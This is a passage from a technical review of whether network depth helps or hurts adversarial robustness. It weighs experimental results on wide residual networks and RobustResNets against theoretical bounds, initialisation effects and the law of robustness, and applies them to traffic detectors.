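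Extra blocks may still affect robustness, depending on their stage. Suppose that each extra block in the first or second stage raises robustness by 0.2 points and each extra block in the last stage lowers it by 0.4. In a grid where the numbers of blocks in the three stages vary independently, the average effect of one more block is (0.2 + 0.2 − 0.4) / 3 = 0, and robustness shows no linear trend with total depth. But putting more blocks in the first two stages and fewer in the last could raise robustness by several points.

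Huang, Lu and colleagues ranked the networks at each total depth by robustness, and the rankings fit this explanation. The most robust networks split most of their blocks evenly between the first two stages, while the least robust had most of theirs in the last. Averaged over the best networks, the ratio of depths across the stages was 2:2:1. The corresponding ratio for width was 2:2.5:1, in multiples of each stage's basic number of channels.

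Two research groups, using different versions of adversarial training, found that the last stage should be small. But both used a weight decay of 0.0002, so their agreement does not rule out that this value was too low for the larger networks.

### Dividing a fixed amount of computation

Huang, Lu and colleagues then asked how to spend a fixed number of FLOPs. More blocks leave less for channels, and they describe the balance by the depth share:

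r = ΣD / (ΣD + ΣW)

ΣD is the total number of blocks in the three stages, and ΣW is the sum of the stages' widening factors. WRN-28-10 has 12 blocks across the three stages and a widening factor of 10 in each, so its depth share is 12 / (12 + 30) = 0.29. As the share increased from 0.3, robustness rose steadily, peaked at about 0.7 and then fell rapidly.

The share of 0.7 depends on the paper's units, because the formula adds blocks to widening factors. It doesn't mean that 70% of any physical quantity goes to depth. Counting layers instead of blocks would double ΣD and move the same peak to 0.82. Measuring width in multiples of 32 channels instead of 16 would also move it to 0.82.

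Translating it into layers makes it easier to judge. The researchers' smallest design at the recommended share, WRN-A1, has stages of 14, 14 and 7 blocks with widening factors of 5, 7 and 3. Computation grows in proportion to the number of blocks and to the square of the width. Starting from WRN-A1 and keeping its FLOPs roughly constant, other depth shares would correspond to these networks:

| Depth share | Blocks | Layers | Average widening factor | Position on the curve |
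|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 11 | 26 | 8.8 | Start of the rise |
| 0.5 | 20 | 44 | 6.6 | Rising |
| 0.7 | 35 | 74 | 5.0 | Peak |
| 0.9 | 86 | 176 | 3.2 | Steep decline |

The decline at the far end may be due as much to the difficulty of training such networks as to their vulnerability, since every network trained for 100 epochs with the same initial learning rate.

The curve also fits the earlier grid of depths and widths. All twelve networks in that grid have depth shares between 0.17 and 0.41, the range where robustness rises with depth share. Going from WRN-28-20 to WRN-46-15 raised the share from 0.17 to 0.32 at about equal FLOPs, and robustness increased, consistent with the curve. The standard wide residual networks are all wide and shallow by this measure, including the 70-layer WRN-70-16 at 0.41. A researcher who started from a network beyond the peak would instead find that fewer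 layers and more channels improve robustness.

Last-stage blocks have more weights per FLOP, so a network with a small last stage has fewer parameters for its FLOPs. WRN-A1 needs about as much computation as WRN-28-10 but has roughly half as many parameters. This matters less along the curve. If the proportions between the stages stay fixed, parameters and FLOPs both grow with the number of blocks times the square of the width, so holding one constant nearly holds the other constant. Although the curve is described in terms of FLOPs, it is therefore also evidence about depth at nearly equal parameter counts.

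Comparisons between the recommended and standard networks are weaker evidence about depth, because the proportions between stages also differ. WRN-A1 was more robust than WRN-70-16 with about a fourteenth of the parameters, but it has 74 layers and WRN-70-16 has 70, so depth can hardly be the reason.

A shallower network with better proportions can also be more robust than a deeper one at about equal FLOPs. WRN-34-R, the redesign with wide early stages and a narrow last one, needs 19.1 billion FLOPs, and WRN-46-14 needs 18.6 billion. Over three training runs, the 34-layer network averaged 53.23% accuracy under AutoAttack and the 46-layer one averaged 52.63%.

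### A new block or better proportions?

Huang, Lu and colleagues combined their proportions with a redesigned block and called the results RobustResNets. They compared these with wide residual networks that need about the same computation. The figures are robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, averaged over three seeds:

| FLOPs | Standard network | Parameters | Robust accuracy | RobustResNet | Parameters | Robust accuracy |
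|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 billion | WRN-28-10 | 36.5 million | 51.66% | A1 | 19.2 million | 54.42% |
| 10 billion | WRN-34-12 | 66.5 million | 51.97% | A2 | 39.0 million | 55.49% |
| 19 billion | WRN-46-14 | 128 million | 52.63% | A3 | 75.9 million | 55.84% |
| 39 billion | WRN-70-16 | 267 million | 52.80% | A4 | 147 million | 56.29% |

The new networks lead by 2.8 to 3.5 points. The standard deviation between runs of the standard networks was at most 0.29 points, so chance is an implausible explanation for the lead. The new networks are also much deeper, with 35 to 68 blocks compared with 12 to 33, so it would be easy to attribute the whole lead to depth.

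The block accounts for much of it. In a separate experiment, the researchers kept the arrangement of WRN-70-16, with 11 blocks per stage, and changed only the inside of the blocks. They measured accuracy under 40 steps of an attack with a margin loss:

| Change to the block | Robust accuracy | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Two 3×3 convolutions (standard) | 54.52% | |
| Bottleneck: a 3×3 convolution between two 1×1 convolutions | 55.07% | 0.55 |
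| Channels split into parallel groups | 55.53% | 0.46 |
| Groups connected one after another | 56.94% | 1.41 |
| Channel reweighting with an extra skip connection | 57.78% | 0.84 |

The total gain is 3.3 points at almost constant size and computation. Part of it may still come from added layers, since a bottleneck block has three and a standard block has two. Switching to bottleneck blocks adds 33 layers across the network's 33 blocks and accounts for about half a point of the gain.

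Comparing the network in the last row with RobustResNet-A4 also tests the new proportions by themselves, because both use the same finished block and the same amount of computation. The network in the last row, with 33 blocks and 270 million parameters, scored 57.78%, and A4, with 68 blocks and 147 million parameters, scored 57.9%. Under twenty-step PGD, A4 scored slightly lower, at 60.26% against 60.48%. Roughly doubling the number of blocks and narrowing them cut the parameters by almost half but did not improve robustness.

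The proportions did help with the old block. Huang, Lu and colleagues report gains over standard wide residual networks of about 2.5 points from the proportions alone, 3 from the new block alone and more than 3.5 from both, so the two improvements evidently overlap. One possible reason is that bottleneck blocks already add layers, so a network built from them starts closer to the best depth. The 2.5 points also include the effect of a smaller last stage, so they don't measure the effect of depth alone.

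Better training reduces A1's advantage further. With the ordinary recipe, A1 leads WRN-28-10 by 2.8 points. With longer training, averaged weights and stronger data augmentation, A1 reached 59.39%, compared with 57.50% for another group's WRN-28-10, a lead of 1.9 points. When both had 500,000 extra images, the scores were 63.70% and 62.80%, a lead of 0.9 points. These comparisons are across papers, so the recipes may differ in other ways, but they suggest that some of the benefit of a better architecture comes from compensating for limited data and short training.

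### Experiments and rankings that vary only size

Several results cited in this debate do not vary depth alone, and some do not vary it at all. In the RobustResNet comparison, the standard networks grow from 28 layers at width 10 to 70 layers at width 16. Their size increases more than sevenfold, but their robust accuracy rises by only 1.1 points. This shows that scaling depth and width together achieves little with that recipe, but it does not separate the effect of one from the other.

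Huang, Wang and colleagues scaled width alone, using their 34-layer design with the narrow last stage:

| Parameters | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under twenty-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 1.07 million | 80.61% | 50.90% |
| 4.27 million | 84.31% | 54.07% |
| 17.05 million | 87.00% | 54.99% |
| 38.33 million | 87.68% | 55.33% |
| 68.12 million | 88.12% | 55.35% |

In the table, the first fourfold increase in size gains 3.2 points and the second gains 0.9. Beyond 38 million parameters, robustness stops improving, although clean accuracy still rises. Researchers could easily have concluded from early experiments with small networks that more capacity always helps under adversarial training. Starting size also matters when comparing depths, because an extra layer that adds useful capacity to a network with one million parameters may not help one with 60 million.

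Public rankings are even less informative because their networks differ in training as well as size. In comparisons of transformers with convolutional networks, the type of layer differs too.

Salvatore and colleagues looked for a different property that could explain robustness across 18 networks. For each class, they estimated the number of dimensions of the set of all inputs that a network assigns to that class with more than 90% confidence. For a standard WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10, one estimate was about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible dimensions, compared with about 10 for real photographs of a class. A set with so many dimensions comes close to almost any image, so a small perturbation would easily reach it. Networks whose sets had fewer dimensions had higher robust accuracy.

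The study doesn't isolate depth, but measuring these dimensions in matched networks such as WRN-28-20 and WRN-46-15 could show how depth affects robustness in cases where it does. Salvatore and colleagues also found that even the most robust networks had far too many dimensions in most classes, and they consider all current networks much less robust than human vision.

### Two, four and six layers

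All the image networks in these grids have at least ten layers, whereas elShehaby and Matrawy's traffic detectors have two to six. In *Concave Certificates*, Chu (2026) tested that shallower range on MNIST, with depths of 2, 4 and 6 at a fixed width of 1,024. The four-layer network has two convolutional layers, a fully connected layer of 1,024 units and an output layer. Chu trained on only 1,000 images, altered by a one-step attack, and repeated each setting ten times. Chu used three versions of the attack, which respectively limited the largest change to any pixel, the Euclidean length of the change, and the sum of all changes.

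Chu measured the gap between accuracy on the training images and on the test images to see whether it grows quickly with network size, as some theoretical bounds on it do. The gap did not grow sharply with depth or width. It widened when Chu reduced the number of input pixels from 3,136 to 196, but Chu varied the input size only in the four-layer network, so the result doesn't show whether depth matters more when there are few inputs.

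A stable gap between training and test accuracy is little help in judging which depth is most robust. Suppose a two-layer network gets 70% of the attacked training images and 60% of the attacked test images right, and a six-layer network gets 95% and 85%. Both gaps are 10 points, but the deeper network is far more robust. If the six-layer network got 50% and 40% instead, the gap would be the same and the deeper network would be far less robust.

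The design would suit the original question well if it used a many-step attack instead of a one-step attack and reported robust accuracy on the test images as the main result. It has ten runs at each of three depths, which is more repetitions than any of the larger grids had. Adding a version with equal parameter counts would separate the effect of depth from that of size in the range where the case for shallow networks began.

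## What does theory predict?

Theoretical results conflict on whether depth hurts robustness, as experimental results do. The best-known argument that it does bounds the network's sensitivity to input changes by the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants, as many robustness proofs do. If every layer has a constant above 1, this product grows exponentially with depth.

### The product bound

Huang, Wang and colleagues give a version of this argument for networks with random weights. Suppose that layer j has hⱼ units, that its weights are independent Gaussian numbers with standard deviation σⱼ, and that the activation function never enlarges a difference, which is true of ReLU. Then the expected Lipschitz constant of a network with n layers satisfies

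Lip(f) ≤ product over j = 1 … n of (√hⱼ₋₁ + √hⱼ) · σⱼ

If the input and every layer have the same width h, and the weights have the common scale σ = 1/√h, each factor is 2√h/√h = 2. The bound is then 2ⁿ, which is 4 for two layers, 64 for six and 1,024 for ten. Huang, Wang and colleagues conclude that deeper networks react more strongly to changes in the input and are less robust.

An upper bound on a network's Lipschitz constant can grow with depth while the true constant stays far below it. Suppose a network has two units per layer. The first layer doubles the first unit's value and halves the second's, the next layer does the reverse, and the pattern repeats. Each layer has a Lipschitz constant of 2, and multiplying these gives a bound of 1,024 for ten layers. But each pair of layers cancels out, so positive inputs pass through the network unchanged. ReLU sets negative inputs to zero, and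 the true constant is 1.

Random layers cancel less completely, but the directions that one layer stretches most are rarely those that the next layer stretches most. ReLU also sets about half of the units to zero. With σ = 1/√h, a random layer keeps the length of a typical small change about the same, and ReLU then halves its squared length, so the change shrinks by a factor of √2 per layer. After ten layers it has 1/32 of its original length, while the bound for the same networks is 1,024.

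The bound also fails to explain the pattern that Huang, Wang and colleagues found in their grid of networks. Their version for convolutional layers depends on the number of channels and the image resolution. In WRN-34-10, with the usual starting weights, it gives a factor of about 29 for each layer in the first stage and 6.6 for each layer in the last. By the bound alone, removing blocks from the first stage should help most, but that made the networks less robust, while removing blocks from the last stage helped. Huang, Wang and colleagues suggest that the early layers need their capacity to learn from attacked images, which would mean that capacity, rather than the bound, explains the pattern.

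### Starting weights

A more detailed theory makes the effect of depth depend on initialisation, the rule for setting the random starting weights. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness in deep learning*, studied fully connected ReLU networks. They measure robustness by "perturbation stability", the average change in the output when the input moves to a random point within distance ε:

P(f, ε) = E ‖∇f(x)ᵀ(x − x̂)‖

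Here x̂ is the random point, and the average also covers the inputs and the random weights. Despite the name, a higher value means a less stable network. For a network with L layers of weights, m units per hidden layer, d inputs and o outputs, their bound for the two most common initialisations is, up to a constant factor,

P(f, ε)/ε ≤ ( √(L³m/d) · e^(−m/L³) + √(o/d) ) · γ^(L−2)

The factor γ is the standard deviation of the hidden weights divided by √(2/m). He initialisation sets the standard deviation to √(2/m) to make up for the half of the signal that ReLU removes, so γ is 1. LeCun initialisation sets it to √(1/m), so γ is √2/2, or about 0.71. With ten layers, γ^(L−2) is 1 under He initialisation and 1/16 under LeCun.

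Zhu and colleagues conclude that depth improves robustness exponentially under LeCun initialisation. Under He initialisation, only the part in brackets changes with depth, and they conclude from the √L³ term that depth reduces robustness at a polynomial rate.

Putting numbers into the formula gives a less tidy result. The table uses 784 inputs and ten outputs, as for MNIST, and leaves out the unknown constant, so only the comparisons between entries mean anything:

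| Layers | He, width 1,024 | LeCun, width 1,024 | He, width 16,384 | LeCun, width 16,384 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 0.11 | 0.056 | 0.11 | 0.056 |
| 6 | 0.26 | 0.065 | 0.11 | 0.028 |
| 8 | 3.6 | 0.45 | 0.11 | 0.014 |
| 10 | 13 | 0.82 | 0.11 | 0.007 |

At the larger width, depth does no harm under He initialisation, because e^(−m/L³) is practically zero. At the smaller width, the LeCun bound rises about fifteenfold between four and ten layers and starts to fall again only beyond about eleven. Unknown constants in the proof could shift these turning points. Still, "depth helps under LeCun and hurts under He" describes the formula only for some combinations of width and depth.

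Zhu and colleagues trained fully connected networks with 2 to 10 layers. As they had predicted, the output became more sensitive with depth under He initialisation and less sensitive under LeCun initialisation.

### Sensitivity without the margin

The contrast between the two initialisations has a more basic problem. As in the weight decay example, the networks have no biases, so rescaling all the weights changes the size of the outputs but not the predicted labels. Multiplying every weight of a LeCun-initialised network by √2 produces a He-initialised network. With ten layers, this makes the output 32 times as sensitive, but it also makes the margin (the gap between the scores of the top two classes) 32 times as large, so the adversarial examples are the same for both networks.

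So before training, the two initialisations produce equally robust networks at every depth, which means depth cannot help one and hurt the other. Training could create a real difference, because the two networks start with outputs of different sizes. Detecting it would require dividing the sensitivity by the margin, as in Kent's susceptibility ratio.

The LeCun result may also reflect poor training. Zhu and colleagues note that deep networks are hard to train from LeCun initialisation because the signal fades from layer to layer. A network that has learned little may give nearly the same output for every input, which would make its perturbation stability look excellent. Clean accuracy at each depth would show whether this happened.

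For a network with one output, averaging over small random perturbations instead of taking the worst one should not change the trend with depth. With 784 inputs, the worst small perturbation changes the output about 35 times as much as a random one of the same length, but both changes are proportional to the length of the gradient. The trends could differ with several outputs, or with perturbations large enough for the gradient to change along the way.

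The theorem also assumes "lazy" training, in which the weights stay close to their starting values. Wide networks come closer to this, and in the theory the usual initialisations lead to it. Zhu and colleagues also derived a condition for non-lazy training, which very small starting weights satisfy. Their robustness bound for that case covers only two-layer networks, in which width improves robustness, so they make no prediction there about depth.

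Their comparison with earlier work shows how much the apparent harm from depth depends on the method of proof. It covers a third initialisation, whose hidden weights have the same scale as He's. Going from 5 layers to 10 multiplies the bound of Huang, Wang and colleagues by about 180. An intermediate bound from another group grows by a factor of only 1.4, if the networks are as wide as its proof requires. The bound of Zhu and colleagues does not grow for sufficiently wide networks. All three are upper limits on the same quantity, so the lowest is the most informative.

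### The number of inputs

According to Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, a network's vulnerability at the start of training depends on how many inputs it has and hardly at all on its architecture. Their reasoning begins with a single unit connected to d inputs. Initialisation normally gives its weights a typical size of 1/√d, so that the unit's value doesn't grow with the number of inputs. An attacker who moves every input by ε in the worst direction shifts that value by about

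ε · d · (1/√d) = ε√d

This corrects the linear argument of Goodfellow and colleagues, in which the shift grows in proportion to d because the weights stay the same size.

For deeper networks, they calculate the gradient by tracing every path from an input to the output. He initialisation gives each weight a variance of 2 divided by the number of inputs to its unit. The 2 compensates for ReLU switching off half the units, and the division compensates for the number of paths, so the average squared gradient is the same for 2 layers as for 20. At the start of training, any growth with depth in Zhu and colleagues' bound for He initialisation must therefore come from the bound being loose.

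The proof assumes that ReLU switches off half of the units regardless of the weights. It also assumes that weights average zero, that weights in different layers are independent, and that weights into the same unit are uncorrelated. These conditions hold at least approximately in an untrained network, but training makes the weights depend on the data and on each other. The theorems do not cover residual networks, although Simon-Gabriel and colleagues expect the same principles to apply.

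"First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension" tested on trained networks the prediction that gradients grow with √d, where d is the number of inputs. It enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels per side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying neighbouring pixels, which adds inputs but no information. The convolutional networks for the four sizes had the same number of parameters and nearly the same structure. After training, clean accuracy did not depend on image size, but the gradients still grew with √d and the networks became more vulnerable. Stronger adversarial training weakened and eventually removed this relation.

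The gradients were also much larger on test images than on training images. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues suggest that, away from the training data, a network's gradients may return to something like their initial values. If so, a theory of untrained networks is more relevant to trained ones than it seems. But the experiment varied the number of inputs, so it does not test whether the gradients of trained networks are independent of depth.

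For the traffic detectors, the theory roughly predicts that going from 30 to 123 features doubles the effect of an attack at the same ε, since √(123/30) is about 2. That fits the general rise in attack success rate (ASR) with feature count in the 2026 study, though not the exception at 12 features. The theory doesn't explain why additional layers should make a detector with 78 features easier to attack.

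### Shallow networks are vulnerable too

Several proofs show that shallow networks have adversarial examples too. Daniely and Schacham (2020, *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*) studied networks with random weights in which each layer is much narrower than the one before. For most such networks and most inputs x, following the gradient changes the sign of the output within a distance of about ‖x‖/√d, where d is the input dimension, ignoring logarithmic factors. For d = 784, that is about 4% of the input's length.

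A random linear function shows where this distance comes from. In high dimensions, a random weight vector w is nearly at right angles to any given input x, so the output w·x is typically about ‖w‖‖x‖/√d. Moving x directly against w lowers the output by ‖w‖ per unit of distance, so the output reaches zero after a distance of about ‖x‖/√d. Daniely and Schacham prove that the gradient of their random networks stays large enough near x for their output to reach zero over a similar distance.

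They also trained networks with 2 to 8 layers and 100 neurons per hidden layer to tell even digits from odd ones. With images scaled to length 28, the theoretical distance is 1. For most of 1,000 images, an attack succeeded within a few units of the original image.

*Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) removed the requirement that layers shrink. Its theorem covers any fixed number of layers, as long as the widths do not differ too extremely. It guarantees an adversarial example within a distance that again falls as 1/√d, but with a constant that grows exponentially with the number of layers. Because this is only an upper limit on the distance, the growing constant does not show that deeper networks are more robust. The product bound has the same weakness, but a careless reading of this result would favour deeper networks instead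 of shallower ones.

At extreme depth, random networks really do stop having adversarial examples. Bartlett and colleagues prove that a suitably wide random network with at least d³ layers probably computes an almost constant function. Each layer brings different inputs closer together. If the angle between two inputs is θ, the next layer changes it to an angle θ′ given on average by

cos θ′ = (sin θ)/π + (1 − θ/π) · cos θ

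Two inputs that start at right angles are 71° apart after one layer, 43° after five and 29° after ten. Eventually the network gives every input the same label, so an attack can't change the label, but the network can't classify anything either. With 78 features, d³ is about 475,000 layers, so this collapse isn't relevant to real detectors. Bartlett and colleagues say it is unknown how sensitivity changes with depth between the two extremes.

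### Training can miss a robust solution

Because real networks are trained rather than random, Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022) studied trained networks with one hidden layer in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*. Their training inputs have length √d and are nearly at right angles to each other. For such data, a robust network with one hidden layer exists. It has one unit for each training example, and each unit is active only near its example. Changing this network's label for an example takes a perturbation of length proportional to √d. No network can improve on that scaling, because the distance between examples is also proportional to √d.

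Ordinary training does not find this network. When gradient descent with very small steps classifies every training example correctly, it moves towards a solution of

minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to yᵢ f(xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training example i

with labels yᵢ of +1 or −1. (It reaches a point that satisfies the first-order conditions for a minimum, which need not be the best solution.) For a linear classifier, solving this problem also puts the decision boundary as far as possible from the training examples. For a network it does not, because small weights do not guarantee a distant boundary.

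Vardi and colleagues prove that every network that satisfies these conditions is vulnerable, whatever its width. If both classes are reasonably common among the m training examples, a single perturbation of length about √(d/m) changes the network's predicted label for all of them when it is subtracted from the examples in one class and added to those in the other. This perturbation is a multiple of the sum of all training inputs, each multiplied by its label.

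A linear classifier has the same weakness. Suppose the input has d = 10,000 dimensions and there are m = 2,500 training examples, each of length 100 and at right angles to all the others. The linear classifier with weights Σyᵢxᵢ/d outputs ±1 on every example, but its weight vector has length √(m/d) = 0.5, so a perturbation of length 2 can bring the output to zero. The network with one unit per example withstands any perturbation up to length 25. Near each example, that network reacts to only one direction, while the linear classifier reacts to all 2,500, which lets an attacker combine many tiny effects.

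The main theorem applies only to training examples and requires fewer of them than the network has inputs. In experiments with larger datasets, the same perturbation still changed almost all the labels, and the length it needed did not depend on the network's width.

*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) extended the proof to new test inputs and much larger training sets. The data form k clusters whose centres are nearly at right angles. The trained network classifies new inputs correctly, but a perturbation of length about √(d/k) changes most of its classifications. A robust network with one unit per cluster again exists. Even a nearest-neighbour rule, which copies the label of the most similar training example, would be more robust than the trained network when the clusters are tight.

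In these results, the trained network is vulnerable partly because it behaves so much like a linear classifier, so a simple decision boundary is not a good reason to expect a shallow network to be safe. However, neither proof covers networks with more hidden layers, so they do not show that depth would help. Both proofs also concern standard training, and adversarial training optimises a different objective.

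### The law of robustness

Another line of theory holds that a robust network needs many parameters. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, consider a model with p parameters that fits n training examples with d inputs each. The labels contain some noise, and the model fits them more closely than the noise should allow, as large networks usually do. Its Lipschitz constant is then, ignoring logarithmic factors, at least about

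√(nd/p)

Fitting n examples takes roughly n parameters. Fitting them with a Lipschitz constant that stays small takes about nd, or d times as many.

The proof starts with a single function whose Lipschitz constant is at most K. The data must satisfy isoperimetry, which means such a function stays close to its average on almost all inputs when d is large. To fit random labels of +1 and −1, it would have to be far from its average on many inputs. The chance that it fits all n examples is at most about e^(−nd/K²). A model with p parameters can represent roughly e^p distinguishable functions, so the chance that any of them fits is at most about e^(p − nd/K²). This chance is practically zero unless K² is at least about nd/p.

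Bubeck and Sellke compared the law with the experiments of Mądry and colleagues on MNIST, in a discussion they call "highly speculative". The images have 784 pixels but vary in far fewer independent ways. If that smaller number, the effective dimension, is 15 to 150, the law requires about 1 to 10 million parameters. In the experiments, robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at 3 million. For ImageNet, the same reasoning gives 10 to 100 billion parameters, whereas robustly trained networks at the time had at most about a billion.

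The formula doesn't include the number of layers. Depth can still matter through the theorem's conditions, which limit the size of the weights and how sharply the network's function changes when the weights change. Bubeck and Sellke show that the limit on weight size becomes necessary once a network has three layers. Without it, a deep network could in principle be smooth with fewer parameters than the law requires, but only by using enormous weights.

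The law also applies to small networks made by compressing large ones. Training a large network and then teaching a small one to imitate it improves the trade-off by at most a logarithmic factor in the size of the large network. Stopping training before the network fits the noise might avoid the law altogether, and Bubeck and Sellke connect this to the benefit of early stopping that Rice and colleagues found.

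Having enough parameters does not make a network robust, though. The trained networks that Frei and colleagues study remain vulnerable however wide they are. The law implies that a small model cannot both be smooth and fit its training data closely, but it does not establish whether training will find a large model that is smooth.

It may also overstate the number of parameters needed for real data, which need not satisfy isoperimetry. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2022) finds that for general data a number of parameters proportional to n may be enough, without the extra factor of d. Its lower bound on the Lipschitz constant for arbitrary data grows as n^(1/d). For the 60,000 MNIST images, this factor is 1.01 with 784 dimensions and 3.0 with an effective dimension of 10, so the bound hardly restricts the constant unless the effective dimension is very low.

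The law concerns the Lipschitz constant and the fit to training data, while a user cares about robust accuracy on new data. More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, connect the two. If σ² is the noise in the labels, R the average squared error on clean training data, K the Lipschitz constant and ρ the perturbation budget, then the average squared error under attack is higher on new data than on training data by at least

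σ² − (√R + Kρ)²

If σ² = 0.04, R = 0.01 and Kρ = 0.05, for example, the gap is at least 0.0175. A smooth model that has fitted noise therefore looks more robust on its training data than it really is. More and colleagues use this gap to derive a lower limit on the Lipschitz constant that again grows as n^(1/d). A finer analysis of low-error models gives a limit that also depends on ρ. Neither the number of layers nor the number of parameters appears directly in these results. More and colleagues note that the parameter count enters only under a further assumption about the data, such as isoperimetry.

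### Predictions for networks of equal size

The table compares the theories on the larger pair of traffic detectors from the worked example, one with a single hidden layer of 1,918 units and the other with five hidden layers of 186 units each. The figures follow from the formulas above, with He initialisation unless otherwise noted. Only figures in the same row are comparable.

| Theory | Quantity | One hidden layer | Five hidden layers | Prediction for the deeper network |
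|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product bound | Upper limit on the Lipschitz constant | 12 | 350 | Possibly much less robust |
| Zhu and colleagues, He | Upper limit on average sensitivity | 0.11 | 9.7 | Possibly much less robust |
| Zhu and colleagues, LeCun | Upper limit on average sensitivity | 0.11 | 2.4 | Possibly less robust |
| Simon-Gabriel and colleagues | Growth with inputs, √d | 8.8 | 8.8 | No difference before training |
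| Law of robustness | Lower limit on the Lipschitz constant, relative | 1 | 0.998 | No difference |

At this size, LeCun initialisation does not reverse the prediction of Zhu and colleagues, because the bracketed part of their formula grows faster with depth than γ^(L−2) shrinks. The proofs about random networks suggest that both detectors will have adversarial examples before training, but do not establish which would be more vulnerable. The proofs by Vardi and colleagues and by Frei and colleagues imply that the one-layer detector would be vulnerable after standard training if traffic resembled the data they assume, but they do not cover the five-layer detector.

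If the deeper detector were equally robust, the upper limits would still be correct, but they would be useless as an explanation. If it were much less robust, the result would fit the product bound without confirming it, since the cause might be something else, such as a learning rate that suits only the shallow network.

The theories' predictions differ more clearly when the network's width changes and its depth stays fixed. Going from one hidden layer of 64 units to one of 1,918 raises the product bound from 4.3 to 12, so the larger network could be less robust. Under the law of robustness, the larger network could be more robust, because the law's lower limit falls by a factor of 5.5. In the theories of Vardi and colleagues and of Frei and colleagues, width should make no difference.

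Measuring the gradient and the margin before and after training would also help. If Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' calculation holds, untrained detectors will have the same average squared gradient at every depth, and any difference between trained detectors in sensitivity relative to the margin will have come largely from training.
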